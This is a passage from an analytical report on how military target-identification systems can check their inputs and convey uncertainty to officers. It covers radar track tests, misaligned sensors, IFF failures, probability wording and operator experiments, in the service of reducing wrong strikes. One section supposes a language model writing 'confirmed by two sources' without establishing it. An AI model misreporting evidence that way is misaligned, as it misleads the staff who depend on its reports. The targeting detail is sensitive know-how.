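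To settle the argument for a particular system, a force would have to test trained crews alone, the program alone, and crews with the program on the same set of targets. Testers would need to know what each target was, which is possible in an exercise with real vehicles and decoys but rarely in war. They should report results separately for when the program was right and when it was wrong, and include targets the program failed to report so that they can count errors of omission.

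The error rate alone wouldn't show whether software reduces the number of wrong strikes, because software also changes how many attacks a force can make. If it cuts the share of wrong strikes from 10% to 5% but allows 500 attacks instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 25. A supporter could answer that more attacks may shorten the war, but would need separate evidence.

### From volunteers to crews

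Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real military procedures for identifying targets. Real crews are more skilled than most volunteers, know the local situation and can often ask someone. They should therefore catch some mistakes that the volunteers missed, and the difference between the cadets and the public supports this. But the cadets were students of about 22 who looked at pictures for course credit, so they only partly resemble real crews.

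Other differences would make real crews do worse. Volunteers weren't exhausted or under fire, and no commander was waiting for their answer. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, while a system in service may be right for weeks before it fails. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that has seen 200 correct alarms in a row may therefore be less likely to question the next one than a volunteer in an experiment would be.

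These experiments also studied people deciding alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell operators to accept any recommendation above a certain score, a wrong approval results from the procedure, not the operator's bias. For all these reasons, the 8.3% measured at West Point can't be used to estimate how many wrong recommendations a real crew would approve. A force could get a better estimate by adding unannounced false targets to its crews' ordinary exercises and counting how many the crews approve.

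## What a decision system can check about its own inputs

Since people overlook some of a machine's mistakes, it makes sense for software to test its data before it recommends an attack. These tests may be an autonomous weapon's only safeguard after launch. Holland Michel (2021) writes in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that such systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data developers used to build and test them. War makes such data hard to collect. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between development and deployment.

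A program can often detect that a sensor has stopped reporting, that an image is blurred, or that an image differs from the ones it was trained on. False data are harder to detect because they can be complete, sharp and similar to the training images. The program can detect them only if they conflict with other information it has.

### Sender, history and age

Message authentication establishes where a message came from and that nobody changed it, but not that its contents are true. If the sender includes a counter in the protected part, the receiver can also reject an old message that someone has recorded and resent. But an enemy who has captured the transmitter and its key can still send messages that pass these checks.

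Signed provenance does the same for the history of the data. Each program that handles a report signs its output together with an identifier for the input it used. The officer's software could then trace "rocket launcher" back through a specific version of the classifier to a specific radar scan, and could detect that two reports came from the same scan or that a step is missing. The signatures don't show that the conclusions were right. At Minab, a perfect chain of signatures would have confirmed only that the Defense Intelligence Agency had listed the school as part of a naval base.

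Whether a system keeps such records depends partly on how a force buys it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI project and an ordinary software project through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found that the controls on data provenance for AI were scattered across supplementary documents, leaving each project office to interpret them for itself. Lugo and Davis are mainly concerned with the data used to train and test models, but an office that neglects provenance records for that data will probably not insist on better ones for battlefield reports.

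A program checks the age of an observation by comparing the time it was made with the program's own clock and applying a limit that suits the fact being observed. If the officer needs the lorry's position to within 100 metres and it may be driving at 60 kilometres an hour, the limit is six seconds. The sensor's clock must agree with the program's, because a two-second error misplaces an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second by 500 metres, and the report may still look recent. A frozen camera can keep sending its last picture with a new transmission time, so the camera has to stamp each picture with the time it was taken. A report that passes the check is recent, but it may have been wrong when it was made.

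### Physical limits

If two detections of the lorry are 10 seconds and 2 kilometres apart, the lorry would have to be travelling at 720 kilometres an hour. A program can reject that speed without any data on rocket launchers. The test doesn't show whether one of the positions or times is wrong, the detections belong to different vehicles, or the object isn't a lorry.

The limits on where an object could be now depend on what the program takes it to be. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. A hypersonic missile could now be almost anywhere on Earth, but an aeroplane would still be in east Asia, and one that had been heading west would probably be near Wuhan.

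Checking measurements against how an object can move is less reliable when the type of object is in doubt. A program that has labelled a low-flying helicopter as a lorry may reject correct measurements because no lorry could move like that. The check can also miss a false label that fits the motion. The Tornado's descent was possible for an anti-radiation missile, which is partly why the Patriot software classified it as one.

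### Agreement with the existing track

A more precise test compares each measurement with the position that the tracking program predicted:

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

ν is the list of gaps between the predicted and measured positions, one for each direction, and νᵀ is the same list written as a row. The matrix S describes the expected spread of those gaps, including the uncertainty of both the prediction and the measurement, and S⁻¹ is its inverse. If the errors in the two directions are independent, the formula divides each gap by its expected spread, squares the results and adds them.

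Suppose the radar finds the lorry 300 metres east and 200 metres north of where the program expected it, and the spread is 100 metres in each direction. Then

d² = (300/100)² + (200/100)² = 9 + 4 = 13

If the measurement belongs to the track and the errors follow a bell curve with the stated spreads, d² exceeds 9.21 only 1% of the time and reaches 13 about once in 665 measurements. The program therefore shouldn't simply add this measurement to the track. The lorry may have turned sharply, the radar may have picked up another vehicle, or the echo may be noise.

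The 99% limit will also reject some correct measurements. A radar that scans every 10 seconds makes 360 measurements an hour, so the limit rejects three or four correct ones each hour.

The test also becomes weaker when the target is out of view. If the lorry has been behind a hill and the spread has grown to 200 metres in each direction, the same gap gives a d² of only 3.25 and passes. A different lorry emerging from behind the hill could also pass. If two lorries are 50 metres apart at a crossroads, with the original spread of 100 metres, a detection of the wrong one may have a d² of about 0.25. A pass means that the detection could belong to the track, but it doesn't show that the vehicle is the same one or that it is a launcher.

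### A radar that points the wrong way

If the crew has set the radar's north 2 degrees off, every vehicle 30 kilometres away appears about 1,050 metres from its true position. The track test may not detect this error immediately, despite its size.

It doesn't, because the prediction comes from the radar's earlier measurements, and those contain the same error. Let R stand for the rotation. The gap becomes Rν and its expected spread becomes RSRᵀ, so

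d² = (Rν)ᵀ(RSRᵀ)⁻¹(Rν) = νᵀS⁻¹ν

The rotations cancel, so the misaligned radar gets exactly the same d² as a correctly aligned one, as long as the tracking program uses only this radar's data and a rule of motion that treats all directions alike. The same would be true of an error of 107 degrees, the figure Iran gave for the launcher that shot down Flight 752. Collecting more data doesn't help, because averaging reduces only random errors.

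Li distinguishes random error from what engineers call unobservability. An imprecise speedometer still gives a vehicle's speed within some margin, but without any motion sensor there is nothing from which to infer the speed, however much time passes. The radar's alignment error is likewise unobservable if the radar measures only unknown vehicles.

As with the Iranian launcher, finding the error requires an outside reference. If a radio mast with a surveyed bearing of 40 degrees appears at 42, the program can detect the error and subtract it. A road map can also help, since a line of lorries that appears to be driving through fields a kilometre from the road suggests an error. But if the software moves every vehicle to the nearest road, it may hide the error and put a lorry on the wrong road. A second radar next to the first would not reveal the error if the crew aligned both using the same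 faulty survey.

### Agreement between sensors

Agreement between sensors is much stronger evidence when their errors are independent, as the arithmetic for the two launcher sensors showed. Disagreement shows that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which one. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote may still give the wrong answer, because two cameras fooled by a decoy will outvote a radar that is right.

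The program must also establish that the sensors are detecting the same object. If it uses the misaligned radar to point a camera, the camera will be aimed at a spot about a kilometre from the lorry. If the spot is empty, the mismatch shows that something is wrong, but if another lorry is there, the camera will appear to confirm the radar's position. Spazian and colleagues add that redundancy can make a system more complex or weaken human oversight, so adding another sensor doesn't necessarily improve the system.

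### One report by two routes

Sometimes reports that appear to agree come from a single observation. Suppose a drone crew reports the lorry's position to headquarters and to a neighbouring brigade. The brigade plots the position on its own map and sends headquarters a track of the same lorry. Headquarters now has matching positions from two units, but only the drone crew has seen the vehicle. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, describes other ways data streams can become dependent, such as when they use the same map or when one already includes measurements from the other.

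If the drone's estimate of the lorry's position has a spread of 100 metres and the software treats the two reports as independent, it will calculate a combined spread of 71 metres. If the same report arrives by ten routes, the calculated spread falls to 32 metres, even though there has been no new observation of the lorry.

This false precision can make the software reject a better measurement. Suppose another drone, whose measurements have a spread of 50 metres, finds the lorry 200 metres east of the track. With the correct spread of 100 metres for the track, d² is 200² / (100² + 50²) = 3.2, and the software accepts the correction. With the false spread of 32 metres, d² is about 11.4, which exceeds the limit of 9.21, so the software discards the new measurement because it has counted a poorer one ten times.

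*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends monitoring these test values over time and treating persistent deviations as a sign of an overlooked dependence, a timing error or a wrong noise model. In two dimensions, d² should average 2. An average of 6 suggests that the stated spreads are too small, while an average of 0.1 may mean that most of the supposedly new reports are copies of old ones.

It is better to prevent the duplication. The software can discard repeats if each report keeps an identifier for the original observation, but this fails once somebody retypes the report without the identifier. The same text suggests that units exchange innovations instead of complete estimates. An innovation is the difference between a new measurement and the prediction, together with its spread, so it contains less of the information that the units already share.

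### Combining reports of unknown dependence

When nobody knows how far two estimates depend on each other, a program can combine them by covariance intersection. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) cites work by J. K. Uhlmann on this problem from as early as 1996. The method computes

P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

P_A and P_B are the covariance matrices of the two estimates, which contain their squared spreads, and P is the matrix for the result. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and programmers usually choose it to make P as small as possible. The program weights the two positions correspondingly. The weights in covariance intersection add up to 1, whereas the formula for independent estimates would give both terms a weight of 1 and count any shared information twice.

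*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest example, in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, the combined variance is 1/2. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1 for any ω. For the lorry, the spread stays at 100 metres instead of falling to 71, and it would stay there even if the report came by ten routes. As Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, a conservative method like this guarantees that the stated error is not too small.

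That guarantee depends on each estimate's stated error being accurate. If two reports from the misaligned radar both give a spread of 100 metres, covariance intersection will also give a spread of 100 metres, for a position more than a kilometre from the lorry.

The drawback is that the program ignores real improvements. If the two 100-metre estimates did come from independent sensors, their average has a spread of 71 metres, but the program will still use 100 metres and may wait for a measurement it doesn't need.

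Covariance intersection can still help when sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor has a spread of 20 metres north to south and 200 metres east to west, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a spread of 28 metres in both directions, while the formula for independent estimates would give 20. Testing the sensors together to measure their dependence could narrow this gap. Cros and colleagues also propose a method that uses error components the estimates are known to share.

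### Friend, foe or no answer

The transponder queries that the Vincennes and Patriot crews sent are part of identification friend or foe (IFF). Asia Times reports that the older military Mode 4 changes its code once a day, while the newer Mode 5 changes it every few seconds. The more frequent changes make it harder for an enemy to imitate a valid answer.

A valid reply is good evidence that a friendly transponder has answered. The system still has to match the reply to the right aircraft, which the identification supervisor on the Vincennes apparently failed to do. But a missing reply isn't positive evidence of an enemy, according to *Who Goes There*, a study by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment. An airliner has no military codes, a friendly jet may have a broken transponder, and the equipment that sends the query or receives the reply may have failed.

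An aircraft that doesn't answer an identification query is more likely to be an enemy, but how much more likely depends on the share of aircraft that are hostile. Suppose that 95% of friendly aircraft answer, no enemy does, and there are no civilians. If 98 of 100 aircraft are friendly, about five friends and two enemies will be silent, so a silent aircraft has a 29% chance of being an enemy. If half the aircraft are hostile, the chance is 95%. But if the ship's receiver has failed, every aircraft seems silent, and the silence provides no information about which are hostile.

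The USS Gettysburg had problems of this kind before it shot down an American fighter in 2024. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation found that the ship's IFF had malfunctioned repeatedly in the preceding weeks. On the evening of the shootdown, the Link 16 data link was down for about three hours, but the crew believed both systems were working. They also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and they tagged the two fighters they later fired at as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

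Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists several of the IFF faults. The display sometimes showed old data or no Mode 5 replies, and IFF sometimes did not match up with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.

Before software treats an aircraft's silence as evidence, it can test for some of these faults by querying several aircraft that the crew already knows are friendly. If none of them answers, the fault is probably in the ship's equipment. If they all answer, the equipment is probably working, though the silent aircraft may still be friendly and have a faulty transponder.

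### Unfamiliar images and new observations

A classifier can also check whether an image resembles its training data. It reduces the image to a list of features and measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. A large distance is a good reason to distrust the classifier's score. This check might have helped the Air Force's experimental program when its images started coming from a different sensor and angle.

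Checking whether an input resembles the training images is less useful when something harmless looks familiar. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat from several radiators close together for people. Heat that resembles people closely enough to fool the classifier may also resemble the training images closely enough to pass the check. A decoy built to look like a launcher may pass for the same reason. A real launcher covered in snow may fail the check because it looks unfamiliar.

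Most of these checks reuse data the system already has, while a new observation can add independent evidence. For example, a soldier close enough to look under the lorry's cover could settle what it is carrying. But a better observation may take too long, and the Office of Technology Assessment points out that transmitting sensors, such as radar, can give away the observer's position.

### Language models that read reports

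Some systems receive written summaries instead of measurements. As Wood and colleagues describe, companies advertise language models that write briefings and draft reports for military staff. Palantir says that users of its MetaConstellation platform can also ask questions in plain English and get clarification of its outputs. Suppose the officer's staff give a language model three reports:

- **14:02, radar unit:** rocket launcher moving east on the northern road.
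- **14:05, neighbouring brigade:** second source confirms launcher on the northern road.
- **14:09, patrol:** covered flatbed passed the junction at 13:58, heading east.

A capable model can use these to flag that the patrol may have seen the same lorry, that the patrol reported its sighting 11 minutes afterwards, and that the brigade doesn't name its source. It can also request the brigade's original image and a description of what the patrol saw under the cover. A reviewer with 20 seconds per target is unlikely to do all of this. At Minab, such a model might also have detected that the analyst's 2019 notes contradicted the target record, if it had been able to read both.

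The model can't inspect the radar, though. If the brigade answers that its second source was a camera, that answer may also be wrong. A summary can also omit that the classifier scored "flatbed" almost the same as "launcher". The model can routinely request the second most likely label, but it depends on somebody to supply the right answer. Giving the same summaries to a second model doesn't provide independent evidence about the lorry. A model can also write "confirmed by two sources" without having established it, so the staff should require it to name the two original observations.

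The model may not even be able to tell whether the lorry exists. Armies design exercises to resemble operations, with the same message formats, maps and unit names. If an exercise produces these three reports word for word, a model that sees nothing else has no basis for treating them differently from real ones. An "exercise" heading helps only if people attach it correctly, and they may forget it or leave it in place when a real operation begins. The model could ask its user, but the answer would be more text that it can't check.

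A model that mistakes a real operation for an exercise might recommend an attack on weak evidence, on the assumption that nobody can be hurt, and a model that makes the opposite mistake might send out a real order. It is safer for the model to apply the same standard of evidence in both cases, and for equipment outside its control to determine whether an order can reach a live weapon.

### When two situations look the same

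The exercise is an example of a general limit. Let x be everything the system has received. If x is equally likely whether the lorry is a launcher or something else, Bayes' rule gives

P(launcher | x) = P(launcher)

A program's answer depends on its inputs, its stored data and perhaps some random numbers. If two situations give it the same inputs and stored data, it will produce each answer equally often in both, and the inputs don't change the probability that it is in one situation rather than the other. Any internal test it runs is another calculation on the same data, so more intelligence or computing power can't help it tell the two situations apart.

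The limit applies only to identical inputs, and similar inputs often differ in some detail. A better classifier may detect a difference between a launcher and a flatbed that an older one missed. The program can also use the base rate, but that isn't enough to determine whether this particular lorry is a launcher.

Anyone can foresee that a crew will sometimes misalign a radar, even if nobody knows which crew or when. For some of the failures discussed here, then, Holland Michel goes too far in a statement from UNIDIR that calls the failures of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". According to Spazian and colleagues, it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically anticipate, yet knowing that all autonomous systems fail may be a reason to anticipate harm.

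People face the same limit. An officer who sees only a symbol on her screen can't distinguish two situations that produce the same symbol, so replacing the software with another officer at the same screen would not remove the limit.

In practice, people often have more ways to get different inputs than decision systems do. The officer might telephone the patrol, remember that a pipeline company works nearby, or walk over to the radar and see how the crew set it up. But these advantages come from her situation, not from being human. A program that can steer a camera and query the patrol may be able to check more than an officer in a sealed room, while an autonomous weapon with a jammed radio link may have only its own sensors.

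If a force installs the same program in 1,000 weapons, they may all make the same mistake about the same kind of lorry. A thousand officers will also make mistakes, but probably not all the same one, and some may warn the others. This advantage shrinks if the officers all had the same training and use the same database.

### When a check fails or nobody can make it

A system should record whether each check passed, failed or never ran. If it stores only failures, a check that never ran looks the same as one that passed. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake when they assumed their identification systems were working.

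The right response depends on the check:

| Check | If it fails | If nobody can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and provenance | Reject the message and alert the staff | Use the message only as a reason to look further |
| Age | Get a new observation | Treat the information as out of date |
| Physical limits | Reconsider the measurements and the label | Don't count the motion as support for the label |
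| Track test | Keep the measurement separate and start a possible second track | Don't assume that it is the same vehicle |
| Agreement between sensors | Report the disagreement and withhold the identification | Count the reports as one source |
| IFF | Keep the identity as "unknown" | Keep it as "unknown" and give the silence no weight |
| Resemblance to training data | Withhold the label and send the image to a person | Don't treat the score as a probability |

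If the doubt could change the decision, the system should abstain, withholding the identification, recommendation or attack instead of choosing the most likely answer. It can keep tracking the lorry while it requests the missing evidence, and it should report to the officer which check failed. A weapon without a radio link can only break off the attack, which is one of Sari's three designs for cases the weapon can't handle.

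Somebody must also decide in advance what the system will do if time runs out. The Office of Technology Assessment describes two opposite rules for unknown aircraft. During hostilities, the US Navy treated an aircraft approaching a carrier as hostile unless it could be shown to be friendly or harmless, because a single attacker could disable the ship. Pilots defending a large area assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, since other defences would get another chance to stop it. Both rules apply without identifying the aircraft, and they differ because missing an attacker is more dangerous near a carrier. If the target is a lorry that threatens nobody at that moment, or a building that will still be there tomorrow, the system should hold fire.

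Too many checks can make abstention impractical. If seven independent checks each reject 1% of sound data, about 68 of every 1,000 correct recommendations will trigger a false alarm, and busy staff may start to dismiss alarms without looking. Designers therefore need to set the limits for all the checks together and measure how many recommendations the whole set rejects.

A system that abstains when its checks fail can still act on false data that passes them. For example, a radar with a constant direction error will keep producing smooth tracks, so the system's checks won't detect the error. The radar's crew should therefore compare it with a surveyed landmark whenever they move it and at regular intervals afterwards. If that comparison is overdue, the system should treat the radar's alignment as unchecked and withhold any attack that depends on it.

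## How to state uncertainty to a person or a program

The results of a system's checks help the officer only if they reach her in a form she can use. A message such as "hostile rocket launcher, northern road, high confidence" isn't in a usable form, because "high confidence" could mean that the lorry is very probably a launcher, that the evidence is good, or just that a classifier produced a high score. She also can't tell from the message which checks anyone has run.

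Here is the same message rewritten with invented figures:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The covered vehicle on the northern road is an enemy rocket launcher |
| Probability | 70%. It could also be a flatbed carrying pipes (25%) or something else (5%) |
| Basis for the probability | Trials of the classifier on covered vehicles, adjusted for the estimated share of launchers on this road |
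| Source and age | One radar scan at 14:02. The brigade's report of 14:05 may repeat it |
| Not checked | Nobody has looked under the cover. The crew moved the radar at 11:00 and hasn't checked its alignment since |
| What would change the conclusion | A side view that shows a launcher's support legs would raise the probability to 98%, and a clear view without them would lower it to 20%. A drone can take the picture in eight minutes |

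The last row assumes that an analyst would see such legs in 90% of side views of launchers and would mistakenly think they saw them in 5% of side views of other vehicles. With this report the officer would hold fire, because 70% is well below the 90% threshold that applies if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target. She would also know that one picture could probably settle the question.

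The unchecked alignment affects the estimate of the vehicle's position, so that estimate needs its own probability. Suppose a vehicle is 95% likely to be a launcher, 95% likely to belong to the enemy and 95% likely to be close enough to the reported position for the weapon to hit it. The attack depends on all three claims. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is only 86%, which is below the 90% threshold even though each claim passes it separately.

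### Words for probability

American intelligence agencies already have rules for most of these items. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the agencies, and ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203, applies to their analytic reports. Analysts should describe their sources, including how old the information is and whether it still holds. They should also separate information from assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change a judgement. To express a probability in words, they must use one of two sets of terms:

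| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The table gives analysts and readers a shared meaning for "likely", but its bands are too wide for the officer's decision. "Very likely" covers 80% to 95%, so it doesn't tell her whether a target passes a 90% threshold. Even "almost certain" covers 95% to 99%, so if a force made 1,000 attacks on targets that were almost certain to be lawful, between 10 and 50 would hit something that wasn't a lawful target.

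The imprecision grows when someone combines reports. Suppose two independent reports would each raise an even chance to "very likely". If "very likely" means 80% in both reports, together they raise the chance to 94%, and about one target in 17 is wrong. If it means 95%, they raise it to 99.7%, and about one in 360 is wrong.

Directive 203 also distinguishes how likely something is from how confident an analyst is in the basis for that judgement. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Instead of the less clear "hostile, high confidence", the officer might therefore read: "The vehicle is probably a launcher. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one radar scan."

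But analysts and agencies used confidence levels such as "low" and "high" inconsistently because the directive did not define them, according to the US National Intelligence University (NIU). The 2015 version lists what confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still doesn't define the levels.

Likelihood and confidence also can't be fully independent. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities that new evidence could produce, weighted by how likely each is. If an analyst is 99% sure, there can be at most a 2% chance that the next photograph will cut the figure to 50% or less, because a larger chance would pull the average below 99%. "Almost certain, low confidence" is therefore close to a contradiction. At 70%, one picture can easily move the probability to 98% or 20%. Telling the officer how far a particular picture could move the probability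 is more helpful than writing "low confidence", because she then knows which picture to ask for.

### Ratings for sources

NATO staffs attach a different kind of label to raw reports, a two-character code that British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War. It has a letter for the source and a number for the information. In the definitions from a 2003 NATO standard that Dragos posted on a research forum, A means the source is completely reliable, E means it is unreliable, and F means nobody can judge its reliability. For the information, 1 means other sources confirm it, 5 means it is improbable, and 6 means nobody can judge its truth.

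F and 6 mean that there isn't enough information to judge, so they shouldn't be treated as the lowest ratings. A patrol that has just arrived gets an F even if its soldiers are excellent observers. If a program converts the letters A through F into scores from 6 down to 1, it will rank that patrol below a source with a long record of being wrong.

The same reader may also interpret a code in different ways. In Samet's (1975) *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, US Army captains saw reports with different codes about two camps and chose the camp more likely to come under attack. They then gave a probability for each code separately. A captain who had chosen the camp with an A3 report over the one with a C1 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the captains gave the two codes equal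 probabilities or reversed their order, and nearly all the captains were inconsistent at least once.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. In a later experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated reports that consisted only of a code. When asked how accurate a report was likely to be, they rated E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, above A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated A5 above E1. A commander who asks "Can we trust this?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Is this true?"

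Raters are supposed to judge the source and the information separately, but they mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. They may be using the source's reputation to judge the information. If so, an officer who treats the letter and the number as separate evidence counts that reputation twice.

### Percentages, ranges and sets

A percentage avoids arguments about what "improbable" means. In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment that put percentages into two of its main product lines. An analyst can make up "85%" as easily as "very likely", but someone can later check calibration by counting how many of the 85% claims were right. Nobody can score a rating like "B3" this way, because it doesn't predict how often such reports are true.

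A range can show which input is in doubt. Take the earlier sensor that raises an alarm for 90% of launchers and 5% of other objects. If launchers make up between 1% and 4% of the traffic, the probability that an alarm is correct is between 15% and 43%. The whole range is far below the 90% threshold, so the officer doesn't need to find out the exact share of launchers before she holds fire. If the range were 85% to 97%, she would have a good reason to find out.

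A program can also display a set of possible answers, using a method called conformal prediction. Testers first run the classifier on vehicles of known type and find the score that the correct label reaches in 90% of cases. For each new vehicle, the program then lists every type that reaches this score. If the cut-off is 5%, a lorry that scores 90% for launcher, 7% for flatbed and 2% for bus gets the answer "launcher or flatbed". The officer can see at once that the lorry could be a flatbed.

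As long as the new vehicles resemble the test vehicles, about 90% of the sets will contain the correct type, averaged over all vehicles. If ambulances make up 1% of the traffic, the program could leave "ambulance" out of every set and still be right for up to 99% of vehicles. Testers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each type, but they need enough pictures of ambulances.

### Telling soldiers how far to trust an aid

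Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises several experiments by Canadian defence researchers on what happens when people learn how reliable an identification aid is. In these experiments, a device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. As with aircraft, the lack of a reply doesn't prove that the person is an enemy.

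Researchers need to distinguish soldiers who identify people better from soldiers who just shoot more or less readily. They use two rates, the share of enemies a soldier fires at (hits) and the share of friends he fires at (false alarms). Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A soldier with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.6. So does one with 98% hits and 30% false alarms. The second soldier isn't better at recognising enemies, but he is more willing to fire. This willingness is called response bias, and the best level depends on how common enemies are and how bad each mistake is. A soldier should fire only if what he sees is more probable for an enemy than for a friend by at least this factor:

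(friends ÷ enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of missing an enemy)

Suppose shooting a friend is nine times as bad as missing an enemy. If 60% of the people who don't answer the query are enemies, the soldier needs strong visual evidence to justify shooting. What he sees must be at least (40 ÷ 60) × 9 = 6 times as likely with an enemy as with a friend. If 90% are enemies, that factor is only 1. He can't choose sensibly between these levels of evidence unless he knows what share of the people who don't answer are enemies.

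Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people can estimate an aid's reliability for themselves. Bryant reports that participants found this difficult. Those who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability were not closely related to how much they relied on it. When the experimenters told participants its true reliability, they relied on the aid much more appropriately, judged by how close their response bias came to the best level. This is fairly direct evidence for telling users how often a system is right.

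Another experiment, published by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson in 2011, compared ways to display reliability that changes over time. One was a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a continuous proportion. The experiment also compared showing reliability and the target's identity together with showing them separately. Participants had higher sensitivity with the fading graphic, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined both kinds of information. The second result makes sense, because anyone who reads "unknown" on a combined display also sees how reliable that label is.

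Telling people that position data was out of date did not help them avoid shooting at friends. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had 24 people play an infantry soldier in a computer simulation. Compared with no aid, a rifle-mounted transponder query and a hand-held map of friendly positions each increased hits and reduced false alarms. In a second experiment, also with 24 people, the map updated ten seconds late. Participants shot at significantly more friends, whether or not the experimenters had told them about the delay.

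The difference probably comes from what each disclosure allowed people to do. A soldier who knows an aid's error rate can demand more evidence before firing, but he can't work out where his friends are now from knowing that the map is ten seconds old. A friend walking at 1.5 metres a second may be 15 metres from his symbol. The map then shows no friend where he is standing, which looks like evidence that he is an enemy. A designer could instead draw each friend as a circle covering everywhere he could have walked since the last update, so that the soldier can see the effect of the delay when deciding whether to fire.

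A vague warning can make decisions worse. In another simulation that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists read a short briefing before each block of 12 encounters. When the briefing mentioned a general threat, they reported more enemies. They did not become significantly better at detecting real ones, and they wrongly identified somewhat more friends and neutral people as hostile, although this last effect was marginal. A warning that "launchers are active in your area" could affect the officer similarly. An estimate of how many launchers are on the road compared with flatbeds would be more useful to her.

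A target report should also name the harmless vehicles that share a launcher's features. In one experiment, participants shot more friends when friends sometimes had a conspicuous feature normally associated with enemies. When the enemies' features were uncertain instead, participants missed more enemies but shot no more friends.

Telling users about an aid's bias is more complicated, because it may influence which targets they identify. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes a Canadian study of an automatic target detector. Before the test, the researchers told each soldier the detector's reliability, usually between 50% and 100%, and its bias, meaning how likely it was to detect a soldier compared with a civilian. Researcher Justin Hollands told the magazine that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with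 it. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

The quoted result doesn't show that disclosure succeeded, although the magazine took it that way. If a detector reports too many soldiers, its users should discount those reports, and following the bias more closely would be a mistake. If the detector is better at finding soldiers than civilians, following it could be reasonable. Knowing how many civilians each group identified as soldiers would settle whether disclosure helped.

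All these participants decided alone, as real or simulated foot soldiers, while the officer at a headquarters reads a report, has a staff and may have minutes to decide. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* offers a way to study people in a position closer to hers. The researchers changed a military map display to show the uncertainty of a program's target identifications. One design showed it in a label beside the target, and another showed it only when the user pointed at a dot. A simulator supplied the events and paused at decision points so that the researchers could assess what users understood.

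The second design leaves the map less cluttered, but a hurried user may never point at the dot. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on small readouts, but the air-warfare adviser didn't look at them. If the officer has 30 seconds, she should be able to see the probability and the most serious unchecked item without doing anything. The rest of the rewritten report can appear when she asks for it.

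### Warnings that block approval

People ignore warnings partly because most warnings turn out not to indicate a problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and a warning that a record is old appears on 40 of the 50 wrong records and 380 of the 950 correct ones. Only 40 of the 420 warnings, or about 10%, are on wrong records. A reviewer who investigates ten of these warnings has a better than one-in-three chance of finding no errors, and may understandably stop checking.

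A more specific warning deserves more attention. Suppose the program also warns when a public map shows a school or hospital at the aim point, and this happens for 30 of the wrong records and 19 of the sound ones. Then 61% of these map warnings are right. If a commander's threshold is 90%, a map warning puts the target far below it, because the probability that the target is valid falls from 95% to 39%. An age warning lowers that probability to just over 90%, so the target still meets the threshold.

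A warning can be advisory, letting the user continue, or it can block approval until someone resolves it. The main argument for blocking is that a person in a hurry must then deal with the warning before attacking, whereas they can simply ignore an advisory one. If the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike had blocked approval, the commanders who reportedly bypassed them would at least have had to leave a record of who overrode what.

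There are serious objections to these blocks. In the example, map warnings would block 19 lawful attacks, and false labels on public maps could increase that number. People could die if a ship has seconds to stop a missile and a block delays it. Users may also learn to clear blocks by reflex, as people do with dialog boxes. If the software accepts a click on "I have reviewed this warning", the block causes a delay without adding any evidence.

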